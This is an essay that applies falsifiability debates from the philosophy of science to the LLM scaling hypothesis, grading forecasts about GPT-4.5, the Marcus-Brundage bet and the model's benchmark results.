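If falsifiability were enough to make a claim scientific, astrology could be a science. Laudan, who called the criterion a "toothless wonder", points out that astrologers can meet it by naming some observation, however improbable, that would change their minds. So can flat-Earthers, Big Foot searchers and builders of perpetual motion machines. Failing a test also shows that a claim meets the criterion, since only a testable claim can fail one. Astrology has failed its tests, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008) calls it thoroughly refuted, citing, among other work, a double-blind test published in *Nature* in 1985.

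Laudan also objects to treating some claims as more scientific because they are more testable. He argues that the only worked-out theory of degrees of testability, Popper's, can compare two theories only when one entails the other. Even if relativity were more testable than astrology, he says, that wouldn't make it more worthy of belief, because testability depends on what a claim means and not on the evidence for it. He also rejects successful surprising predictions as the mark of science, since some scientific theories have made many of them and others few or none. He would drop the word "unscientific" and ask only whether a claim is well supported.

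Some of Popper's defenders reply that he never meant falsifiability to be sufficient, and that he also required people to test a theory energetically and accept the results. Some of what he wrote supports this reading. He complained in 1957 that astrologers made their prophecies too vague to fail. He also held that some of Marx's early predictions were testable and turned out false, after which Marx's followers reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper wrote in what seems to be his last statement on the matter that a theory is scientific "if and only if it is falsifiable". The extra requirements are therefore better regarded as an improvement on Popper's view than as a description of it.

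Boudry (2013), in *Loki's Wager and Laudan's Error*, makes that improvement explicit by also requiring that a theory has survived repeated attempts to falsify it, which excludes astrology. Laudan had already objected to such criteria because scientists discuss new, untested conjectures, and because there is excellent evidence for claims that nobody calls science, such as that Francis Bacon did not write Shakespeare's plays. Boudry answers that Laudan confuses the minor problem of separating science from respectable fields such as history with the problem of telling claims that deserve belief from counterfeits. This distinction answers the Bacon example, though it deals less well with untested conjectures, which have not yet earned belief but are hardly counterfeits.

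In *The Demarcation Problem*, Pigliucci gives up the search for necessary and sufficient conditions and treats scientific status as a matter of degree. He grants that creationists make testable claims, such as that the Earth is only a few thousand years old. In his view, creationism fails as a science because its defenders, when geologists contradict them, say that the dating methods are flawed, that the laws of physics have changed, or that God created a young world that looks old.

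The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo sees this kind of behaviour as the central problem. In *Revisiting Popper's Demarcation of Science 2017* (2017), a character in a dialogue suggests that Popper should have asked when an inquiry into a theory is unscientific, rather than when the theory is. Mayo (2018), in *Excursion 2 Tour II (3rd stop)*, adds that Popper knew astrology was falsifiable, and that the fault lies in clinging to theories after they have been falsified. She counts agreement with a theory as "bad evidence, no test" if it is very easy to find. She endorses the rule that facts that might refute a hypothesis must have at least as good a chance of emerging as facts that confirm it. The rule comes from the committee that investigated Diederik Stapel, a social psychologist who had invented his data.

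Mayo's version is the most useful for the dispute about scaling because it focuses on how people looked for evidence, though Mayo concedes Laudan's main point that falsifiability alone doesn't separate science from its imitations. Somebody who tries a new model until it makes a stupid mistake, and publishes it, has not tested the theory that such models understand nothing, because the search would probably have turned up such a mistake in any model. A company that publishes its ten best demonstrations has not tested the opposite theory either.

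### A weak and a strong scaling hypothesis

In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) asked whether the hypothesis is falsifiable in Popper's sense, eight months before GPT-4.5 came out. They distinguished a weak version, in which a model's loss on unseen test data falls as a power law as compute grows, from a strong version, in which new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls. The weak version is close to the loss claim, and the strong version is close to the capability claim, except that the capability claim does not require the new abilities to be unexpected.

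Rushing and Gomez-Lavin connect the two versions through what they call the compression hypothesis. A model can't predict unseen text by memorising, so it has to find compact regularities, which supporters believe amount to a simulation of whatever produced the text. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said that predicting the next token well "means that you understand the underlying reality" behind it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin find some evidence for this. Models that work with the board game Othello, for instance, can form an internal representation of the board that affects the moves they choose.

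The claim that training finds a simple description is harder to check. Researchers usually judge a model's complexity by its number of parameters, which can mislead badly. The family of functions sin(ωx) has only one parameter, ω, but is infinitely complex by a standard measure, because varying ω can divide any number of suitably chosen points into two groups in every possible way.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider the weak version easy to falsify, because either the loss fits a power law or it doesn't. That is right in principle, but they describe the weak version once as the claim that loss decreases with compute and once as the claim that it decreases as a power law. A larger model whose loss fell by clearly less than the curve predicted would refute the power law, but not the claim that loss decreases. They give a flattening of the loss as an example of a falsifying result, but that would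 not be enough to refute the power law, since total loss flattens as it nears its floor even when the power law holds.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also say what the exponent should be, giving a range of 0.07 to 0.35 in one passage and 0.1 to 0.35 in another. The exponent for compute that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 was 0.05, which is outside both ranges. Taken literally, a hypothesis with either range was already false when Rushing and Gomez-Lavin wrote, and the graph they reproduce to illustrate the scaling laws comes from the study that refutes it. The range was only meant to summarise earlier results, so nobody would reject the hypothesis for this reason, but that also means the range does not make the hypothesis any more falsifiable.

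Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the weak version "empirically uninteresting" because people care about loss only for its connection with ability. Without that connection, a broken scaling law would matter little. Their judgment is fair if the question is whether machines can think, but it is too harsh on the law as an engineering tool, since they themselves explain that developers rely on it to plan large training runs.

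They mainly criticize the strong version of emergence. Following Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, they define an emergent ability as one that appears unpredictably and sharply, going from almost nothing to near its maximum. They prefer this to the looser definition of an ability that small models lack and large ones have, under which nearly everything a child learns would be emergent. But if the abilities are unpredictable by definition, nobody can derive a prediction about any of them. The only claim left is that ever larger models may lead to new abilities, which no observation could contradict. Cognitive scientists also speak of emergence, but they start from abilities that people are known to have and try to explain how simpler parts produce them, so they make definite claims that could be wrong.

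A second objection concerns measurement. Schaeffer and colleagues found that apparent leaps in arithmetic by OpenAI's GPT models disappeared under a different scoring rule, and that they could produce apparent leaps in image models by choosing a suitable scoring rule. Suppose an answer has five digits and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability p⁵, so as p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of fully correct answers goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. A test that gives credit only for complete answers shows a sudden leap where one that counts correct digits shows steady progress. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin accept that this does not explain every reported leap.

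Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also doubt that tests designed for people measure the same thing in machines. Commentators had credited GPT-4 with an IQ of 150 and Anthropic's Claude 3 with 100. An IQ test measures something in people because their results on different reasoning tasks are strongly correlated. The models' results lack the corresponding pattern, so they call the machines' scores effectively meaningless. Psychologists who test apes can at least argue from evolution that a species that cooperates and competes needs to keep track of what others know, but nobody has a comparable account of what a language model's abilities are for. They do not conclude that the models lack intelligence, because a property can exist before anyone can measure it, as temperature did before the thermometer.

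### Naming abilities before training

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin conclude that, before a larger model exists, supporters of scaling should predict exactly which abilities will emerge. They want researchers to use several scoring rules and to preregister these predictions, which means publishing the hypothesis and the planned analysis in advance. They also ask for a theory that explains why a model of a given size should have those abilities.

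The demand for advance notice is sound, and Popper made it too. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he wrote that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". If a company tracks 100 abilities, and each has an independent 5% chance of appearing to improve suddenly through noise alone, the chance that at least one will appear to do so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. If the company has to name one ability beforehand, the chance that noise will make that ability appear to improve suddenly is 5%. An announcement that a new model has acquired a surprising ability is therefore almost worthless as evidence when nobody knows how many abilities the company checked.

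A prediction can be falsifiable without naming the exact abilities, though. A physicist can't say which atom in a lump of radium will decay next, but can predict very precisely how many will decay in an hour, and a wrong count would refute the theory. A supporter of scaling could similarly publish a list of 50 tasks at which the current model scores below 10%, and predict that a model with ten times the compute will score above 60% on at least five of them. That prediction could fail even though it doesn't specify which five. The strong version is hard to refute because its list of possible abilities is open-ended, so some ability can always count as new, and not merely because the abilities are unpredictable.

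A supporter can also drop unpredictability from the hypothesis and claim instead that scores on a given task rise steadily as loss falls. This version of the capability claim can be refuted. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin partly allow for this, since they call the strong version unfalsifiable only "in its current guise".

It may not be possible to make such predictions reliably. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) describes a divided literature on forecasting a large model's task performance from smaller ones. Some researchers find straight-line trends after a simple transformation of the scores, while others report abilities that appear abruptly or performance that gets worse with size. A supporter who names five abilities and gets three wrong may therefore have a poor forecasting method rather than a false view of scaling. Asking for predictions in advance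 is still reasonable, because people who can't yet say what the next model will be able to do have no basis for claiming its abilities as a success for their theory.

GPT-4.5 could not have met the standard, because OpenAI promised novel capabilities in general terms without listing them. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin address their demand to supporters of scaling, but it applies equally to critics who say that scale cannot make up for a crude method of learning. Those critics could name tasks that the next model will fail and the score that would count as passing. Otherwise, they can say afterwards that whatever the model does was never the kind of ability they meant.

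## What was forecast, and whether informal forecasts can be tested

Both sides had been making public forecasts about larger models for three years before GPT-4.5 came out, though hardly anyone named tasks and scores. The original wording matters because the forecasters' later summaries are often more definite than what they first wrote.

### Forecasts from before the Orion report

Marcus made his best-known forecast on 10 March 2022, in an essay for the magazine Nautilus called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. The text is more hedged than the title. He wrote that deep learning "may already be running into scaling limits" and that diminishing returns were "perhaps" close. He cited research from DeepMind and elsewhere on models larger than GPT-3, in which scaling had begun to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He gave no date by which the limits would become clear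 and no score that would show a limit had been reached. His proposed remedy was hybrid systems that combine neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of older software.

Two months later Nando de Freitas, then a researcher at DeepMind, took the opposite view: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, quotes this as typical of the period. But there was some doubt inside OpenAI too. Ilya Sutskever, who was then still at the company, spoke in Stanford eCorner's *The Future of Deep Learning* (2023) of "a period of time where a lot of progress came from scaling" and said that things would now change a little. He still expected robust progress from improvements in many areas at once.

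Marcus returned to the subject in April 2024 with *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*, which plotted scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Scores rose steeply from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again to GPT-4, but only slightly from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had just released. Results on a New York Times word puzzle were similar. Marcus called the MMLU graph tentative evidence, but he saw "numerous signs that we have reached a period of diminishing returns" and wrote, "The wall that I once warned about, in 2022, may finally be approaching."

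Marcus himself pointed out one weakness of the graph: scores cannot exceed 100%. A rise from 85% to 92.5% would look small beside the earlier jumps, yet it would halve the number of errors. The choice of models is a bigger problem. Marcus suspected that GPT-4 Turbo was a failed attempt at GPT-5, but he had no evidence that OpenAI had used much more pre-training compute on it than on GPT-4. If OpenAI hadn't, the graph showed what happens without a large increase in pre-training compute.

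Also in April 2024, Elon Musk predicted that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". In May, according to later press reports, Altman told OpenAI's staff that he expected Orion, the model then in training, to be significantly better than the company's last flagship. In June the journalist Garrison Lovely, who writes The Obsolete Newsletter, predicted that the jump to the next generation would not be "nearly as big as the jump from GPT-3/3.5 to 4". His reasons included the small improvements since GPT-4, a shortage of good training data and rumours from people at the labs. Lovely later said that Marcus's April article had influenced him, so the two forecasts were not independent.

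### The Orion report and what followed

On 9 November 2024 The Information, a technology publication, reported that OpenAI's models were improving more slowly. Employees who had used or tested Orion said it was better than earlier models, but the gain was "far smaller compared with the jump between GPT-3 and GPT-4". It did better at language tasks but perhaps not at coding. TechCrunch's *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (2024) added that the company had set up a team to work out how to keep improving its models as new training data ran short. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* repeats another leak, which said Orion had matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through its training.

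The employees' comparison was less damning than it sounded, because compute had increased a hundredfold for GPT-4 but only tenfold for GPT-4.5. Any scaling law would predict a smaller improvement from a smaller increase, so the report could not show whether Orion had fallen short of the curve. But the public did learn from it that people inside OpenAI were disappointed, and after that anyone could forecast a disappointing model by repeating the news.

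Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* collected the reports that came out over the next few days. Bloomberg wrote that Google's next model was falling short of internal expectations and that Anthropic had delayed one of its models. Reuters reported that Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found a rival company, thought the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. "Plateaued" was the reporters' word, and the remarks they quoted directly were vaguer, such as "Scaling the right thing matters more now than ever."

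Within moments of hearing about the Orion report, Marcus wrote in *CONFIRMED* that large language models "have reached a point of diminishing returns", as he had argued in April. He no longer called the evidence tentative.

Altman replied to the reports on 14 November by posting "there is no wall" on X. O'Toole (2024), in *AI Quotation of the Year*, took this to mean that AI would continue to advance towards superhuman ability, with help from new chips and better algorithms. If that is what Altman meant, his claim covered more than pre-training. Progress could also come from reasoning models such as o1, so pre-training could have stalled completely without proving him wrong. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was more specific and more candid that week. He said that "probably the scaling is going to continue", but that he had "nothing but inductive inference" to go on.

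All these men had something to gain. Platformer noted that Anthropic was reportedly raising billions of dollars. Lovely noted that Sutskever's new company had far less money than its competitors and would benefit if people thought scale mattered less.

Sutskever predicted on 13 December 2024 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever predicts major shift in AI development* (2024). He reasoned that compute keeps growing but data does not, because "we have but one internet", according to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*.

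This argument is consistent with the scaling law continuing to hold. In the Chinchilla formula, the data term, B/D^β, falls only if the number of training tokens, D, rises. With β = 0.28, each doubling of the data cuts that term by about 18%. If D stays fixed, adding parameters can only bring the loss down toward E + B/D^β. Sutskever was therefore predicting that one input to the formula would run out, and his prediction depends on the auxiliary assumption that nobody finds a substitute, such as useful synthetic data. If developers found one and loss continued to fall, he could still say that pre-training "as we know it" was over.

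In February 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would release Orion as GPT-4.5. The same day, two weeks before the public could try the model, Marcus concluded that Orion "has failed". Just before the release, he wrote in *GPT 4.5 is no GPT-5* that the model was "unlikely to meet high expectations", citing The Information.

Those expectations were mostly about GPT-5. Marcus wrote that GPT-5 was supposed to solve hallucinations and fix reasoning, but he didn't say who had promised this. Altman's statements were grand but unspecific. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at most mental work). He did not say that pre-training would be enough or that the next model would achieve it. Later that month, as rumours of an imminent superintelligence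 spread, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown complained of "vague AI hype" (Fortune, 2025).

### Grading the forecasts

To check a forecast without asking the forecaster to explain it, a reader needs to know what to measure, what result would fulfill the forecast, the deadline, which model to compare against, and who judges the outcome.

| Forecast | Quantity | Threshold | Deadline | Comparison model | Judge |
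|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, March 2022: perhaps near diminishing returns | Truthfulness, reasoning and others, with no chosen test | None | None | GPT-3 and larger models | None |
| Musk, April 2024: smarter than any one human | None | The smartest human | End of 2025, "probably" | None | None |
| Marcus, April 2024: a period of diminishing returns | Two tests; hallucinations | A model "decisively ahead" | None | GPT-4 | None |
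| Altman to staff, May 2024: Orion significantly better | None | "Significantly" | Orion's completion | Last flagship | None |
| Lovely, June 2024: a smaller jump | None | Not "nearly as big" | Next generation | The jump from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | None |
| Marcus, 9 November 2024: diminishing returns confirmed | None | None | Already reached | Earlier GPT models | None |
| Altman, 14 November 2024: no wall | None | None | None | None | None |
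| Amodei, November 2024: scaling will probably continue | None | None | Roughly two years | The previous ten years of progress | None |
| Sutskever, December 2024: the end of pre-training as we know it | Supply of new data | None | None | None | None |
| Marcus, February 2025: unlikely to meet high expectations | None | "High expectations" | GPT-4.5's release | The hoped-for GPT-5 | None |

None of the forecasters named a judge to decide whether their forecast had come true. Lovely's forecast is the easiest to check because it specifies when to check it and what to compare, although two people could still measure the jumps differently. Marcus's April 2024 article is almost as easy to check. His February 2025 forecast is much harder to check, even though it concerned a particular model, because he could choose whose expectations to count. Altman's four-word statement is the hardest to check.

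### The case against vague wording

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 284 experts to give probabilities for defined outcomes, because he could not score their usual public statements. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Dan Gardner discuss a 2010 open letter in which economists and commentators warned the head of the US central bank that its bond purchases risked "currency debasement and inflation". Inflation stayed low for years. When Bloomberg asked the signatories about this in 2014, one of them, the historian Niall Ferguson, pointed out that they had written "risk" and given no date.

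A forecast of diminishing returns with no date has the same defect. Tetlock also found that experts whose forecasts had failed often said they were merely early. Musk's forecast for the end of 2025 did not come true, and in August 2026 he predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, accuses him of quietly pushing back the date. Marcus's own timing also changed. In 2022 he said the field might "already" be running into a wall, and in 2024 he said the wall might "finally" be approaching.

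Another problem is that people attach different odds to the same words of probability. Sherman Kent, who ran the office that wrote the CIA's national intelligence estimates, gives an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his office had called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what this meant, Kent put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, since he had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged between 80 to 20 against an attack and 80 to 20 in favour.

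Readers could easily disagree as widely about Marcus's "may already" and "perhaps". The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the limits had not arrived in 2022. Marcus would get a very good score of 0.2² = 0.04 from a reader who took "may" to mean 20%, but 0.8² = 0.64 from one who took it to mean 80%, which is much worse than the 0.25 he could have got by saying 50%.

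Kent's solution was to tie each phrase to a range of probabilities, so that "probable" meant about 75%, give or take 12 points. That would help with "perhaps" but not with "diminishing returns", because even a precise probability can't be tested if nobody can tell whether the event has happened.

### What a loose forecast still rules out

A vague forecast can still be tested. "Heap" has no exact minimum number of grains, but a million grains of sand make a heap and one does not. Similarly, nobody can say exactly how large a jump would have contradicted Lovely's forecast, but a GPT-4.5 as far ahead of GPT-4 as GPT-4 was ahead of GPT-3.5 plainly would have.

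Scientific conjectures also tend to start out imprecise, as the scaling hypothesis did. In *An AI rumor you won't want to miss*, Marcus cites Altman's recollection that OpenAI's founders began with a "religious level belief" that deep learning worked and got better with scale. "Then we got the scaling results," Altman said. If we dismissed every forecast that lacked numbers, we would also have to dismiss this early belief, which led OpenAI to look for numerical evidence.

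Sceptics also had less information than the companies. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) plotted the losses of GPT-4 and smaller models on OpenAI's internal code, but gave compute only on a relative scale. An outsider could have extended that curve to a model with ten times the compute, but could not have checked the forecast against GPT-4.5's loss, because the code was private. This partly excuses sceptics for not setting a loss threshold, but it doesn't excuse them for setting no threshold at all, because benchmark scores and prices were public.

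Only an extreme outcome can test a loosely worded forecast. Another hundredfold increase in compute might have produced a result that everyone had to interpret the same way, but a tenfold increase was always likely to produce something in between, where vague forecasts are least useful.

### Which GPT-4.5 would have made Marcus concede?

One way to test a forecast after the event is to imagine different outcomes and check which ones the author had ruled out. Marcus has described the main point of his 2022 essay in at least three ways. In April 2024, he described it as diminishing returns. In November 2024, he said it was that pure scaling would not solve hallucinations or abstraction. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he said the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. The table applies these three claims to five imaginary versions of GPT-4.5.

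| Imaginary GPT-4.5 | Returns are diminishing | Scaling won't cure hallucinations | Scaling won't reach AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat better than GPT-4; still makes things up | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| As far ahead of GPT-4 as GPT-4 was of GPT-3; still makes things up | Refuted | Survives | Survives |
| Somewhat better on benchmarks; almost never makes things up | Unclear | Refuted, if "almost never" is good enough | Survives |
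| The same, but only because it looks up facts in a database | Unclear | Survives | Survives |
| Far ahead of GPT-4 and almost never makes things up, but can't learn a new video game | Refuted | Refuted, with the same condition | Survives |

A model that was far ahead of GPT-4 and hardly ever invented facts would have contradicted two of Marcus's three claims, and he could not have defended them without changing what he had written. GPT-4.5 could not test his claim about AGI, since nobody expected that model to be AGI.

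A large leap without a cure for hallucinations is the most revealing case, because something like it had already happened. GPT-4 came out a year after the 2022 essay, and a reader of Marcus's newsletter objected that it was a significant advance. Marcus agreed that the advance was large, writing in April 2024 that GPT-4 was "vastly better" than GPT-3. He did not conclude that he had been wrong in 2022 to suspect diminishing returns. He had some grounds for this, since he had written "perhaps" and GPT-4 still made stupid errors. But his response suggests that after another leap he would again have said the wall was still ahead, and pointed to hallucinations instead.

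Altman's claim that there was no wall does worse on the same test, because even a complete failure of GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest pre-training run, would not have contradicted it. If GPT-4.5 had been no better than GPT-4, he could have pointed to o1 and repeated the claim.

### Turning a forecast into a bet

Two people who disagree must first settle what would count as losing before they can bet on it. Marcus has sought such bets for years. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) publicly challenged Musk in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, and Marcus says Musk also ignored two later offers of a million dollars.

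Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did agree to a bet. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027:

1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and answer questions about it.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations.
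4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize with little or no human involvement.
8. Write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, on the same condition.
9. Make paradigm-shifting scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same condition.
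10. Turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if Brundage wins, and Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if Marcus wins. Brundage breaks even if his chance of winning, p, is 10/11, or about 91%, because then 2,000p = 20,000(1 − p). The odds therefore imply that Brundage is very confident, but they are little evidence of how confident Marcus is. Both men have promised to donate their full stakes whatever happens, so the bet only decides who picks the charities.

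The bet's terms supply most of what the earlier forecasts lacked. They set a deadline and a threshold of eight tasks, and they require a panel of judges whom both sides accept. A task counts even if AI hasn't performed it yet, as long as it could do so at a modest cost, which the bet suggests could mean a million dollars of compute and ten weeks of one person's work. The AI can be tailored somewhat to each task, but ten completely separate systems would not count. When the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the mathematics task, Marcus and Brundage narrowed it to 20 papers that rest on results already in computer-checked libraries. The AI must convert all 20 papers correctly.

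Settling the bet still requires judgement. Seven of the ten tasks do not mention a major prize, so to reach eight Brundage needs at least one of the three that do, and the judges must decide what deserves a Pulitzer or an Oscar. This makes the bet harder for him than "eight out of ten" suggests. Forecasters on the website Metaculus seem to have agreed. In January 2025, they gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning on the question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

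The bet has just over a year to run. In September 2026 Marcus wrote that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". But Marcus is a party to the bet, not a judge, and the judges have to consider what AI could do at a reasonable cost as well as what it has already done.

A harder case came two months later. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checkers. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) calls the result "truly,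 genuinely amazing" but stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months. If he did, the proof doesn't meet task 9's condition of little or no human involvement. It is more encouraging for Brundage on task 10 because it shows AI producing a very long formal proof, although that task requires starting from a published proof, which Alpöge did not do.

Other bets have ended in clear concessions, unlike the argument over GPT-4.5. Barnett and Besiroglu bet against rapid progress in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, and both conceded in 2023, years before they had expected to. Litt bet that AI would not write a mathematics paper good enough for a prestigious journal, and Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reported his concession in August 2026.

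Forecasters can get much of the same benefit without an opponent. On the day of Sutskever's talk, a writer for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence registered forecasts for the end of 2025 in a survey on AI benchmark scores, risk levels and revenue. A year later the writer reported having been somewhat too optimistic about the benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. Marcus also published forecasts, sorted by confidence, in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*. He predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the Brundage tasks by the end of that year.

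Even the complaint about stupid errors can be made testable. One prediction market asks whether Marcus will still be able to catch leading chatbots in glaring mistakes in 2028. It resolves yes if someone finds three very easy questions that any average teenager could answer and that a leading chatbot gets wrong at least half the time. Strange tricks with unusual tokens don't count. Traders have still argued about what counts as very easy. One of them noted that Marcus thinks a bright and patient seven-year-old could solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, with eight discs. That takes at least 2⁸ − 1 = 255 moves, so not everyone would agree that it is very easy.

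Precise terms can also settle a different question from the one that started the argument. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, Scott Alexander bet on something close to the capability claim, that larger models would fix the errors critics kept finding in smaller ones. The Marcus-Brundage bet doesn't require the improvement to come from larger models. Brundage could win through reinforcement learning, search and symbolic tools, and Marcus could then say that scaling alone had not been enough. Marcus could also win because no AI wrote a great novel, even if pre-training loss fell exactly as the scaling law predicted.

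## What the measurements of GPT-4.5 show

OpenAI published benchmark scores and a price when it released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, but it did not publish the model's pre-training loss until November 2026. Until then, people arguing about whether pre-training still worked lacked its most direct measure. The loss has since proved harder to interpret than the scores.

### Launch scores

OpenAI's launch announcement compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, the company's standard model at the time, and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model, at its highest setting.

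| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| SimpleQA (factual questions), correct | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| SimpleQA, hallucination rate | 61.8% | 37.1% | 80.3% |

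GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o in every row of the table. The AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, has only 30 problems, so GPT-4.5's score means 11 correct answers and could easily have been 9 or 13. Luck can't explain the gap between it and o3-mini, which solved about 26. o3-mini, a reasoning model, also did better on GPQA's graduate-level science questions and at repairing real software. But it answered far fewer factual questions correctly, as one would expect if pre-training supplies knowledge and reinforcement learning trains a model to work through problems.

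GPT-4.5 answered 62.5% of SimpleQA's questions correctly and 37.1% falsely, so it almost never declined to answer. It gave a false answer to about 99% of the questions it didn't get right. OpenAI's larger reasoning model, o1, got 47% right and 44% wrong, so it gave a false answer to only 83% of the questions it didn't get right. GPT-4.5 hallucinated less than o1 because it knew more of the answers, even though it was less likely to decline to answer when it didn't know. OpenAI selected SimpleQA's questions partly because earlier models got them wrong, so the 37% shouldn't be read as the error rate in ordinary use. On PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, OpenAI's system card reported hallucination rates of 19% for GPT-4.5, 52% for GPT-4o and 20% for o1.

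The gains that users noticed were smaller. OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's 57% of the time on everyday questions and 63% of the time on professional ones. *On GPT-4.5*, a review from the time of launch, found advantages in verbal intelligence, detailed knowledge and taste, but advised against using the model for reasoning or code. It also called the available evaluations even less helpful than usual.

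OpenAI's researchers had doubts about public benchmarks. Test questions or close variants of them often appear in models' training data, according to *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, Weights & Biases' summary of an April 2025 discussion among the training team. A larger model may memorize more of them, which would raise its score. This is a reason to discount the launch figures somewhat, though leaked questions seem unlikely to account for a 24-point rise on SimpleQA.

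### An independent index

Epoch AI's capabilities index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The table gives the index scores for GPT-4.5 and some of the models people compared it with.

| Model | Release | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023 version) | June 2023 | 113.0 | 105.1 to 117.6 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
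| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | November 2024 | 129.4 | 125.0 to 131.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 134.9 to 139.4 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 141.5 | 138.6 to 142.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |

GPT-4.5 had the highest score on this index of any non-reasoning model at its release. It scored 11.4 points higher than the original GPT-4, which had scored 13.2 points higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo. The two gains were roughly similar, but the intervals are wide, and the gain since GPT-4 could plausibly be anything from 5 to 19 points.

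GPT-4.5's lead over its contemporaries was much smaller. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had reached 135.8 three weeks earlier, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that can reason before it answers, had reached 141.8 three days earlier. People who tried GPT-4.5 in its first week compared it with those models, and few went back to the GPT-4 of March 2023.

tmychow's extrapolation from Meta's models, which put GPT-4.5 on or above the expected line, rests on eight text-only Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months, so its methods presumably changed little in that time. tmychow also tried a second calculation, which started from GPT-4's scores and assumed that methods become four times as efficient each year, and got very similar results.

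This evidence is useful but not a controlled test. Meta's largest Llama 3 model used about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, so the line has to be extended to more than six times the compute of the largest model it is based on. Meta also trained its two smallest models with help from larger ones, which raises their scores for the compute they used and makes the line less steep than it should be. A reader of tmychow's article added that post-training had become more effective between generations and possibly more focused on the tests. All three problems make it easier for GPT-4.5 to land on the line.

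### Compute, price and withdrawal

OpenAI has never published GPT-4.5's training compute. Ten times tmychow's estimate for GPT-4 is about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, would do a similar number, about 3 × 10²⁶, in three months at 40% of top speed. That cluster size is plausible for 2024, but OpenAI has not confirmed it.

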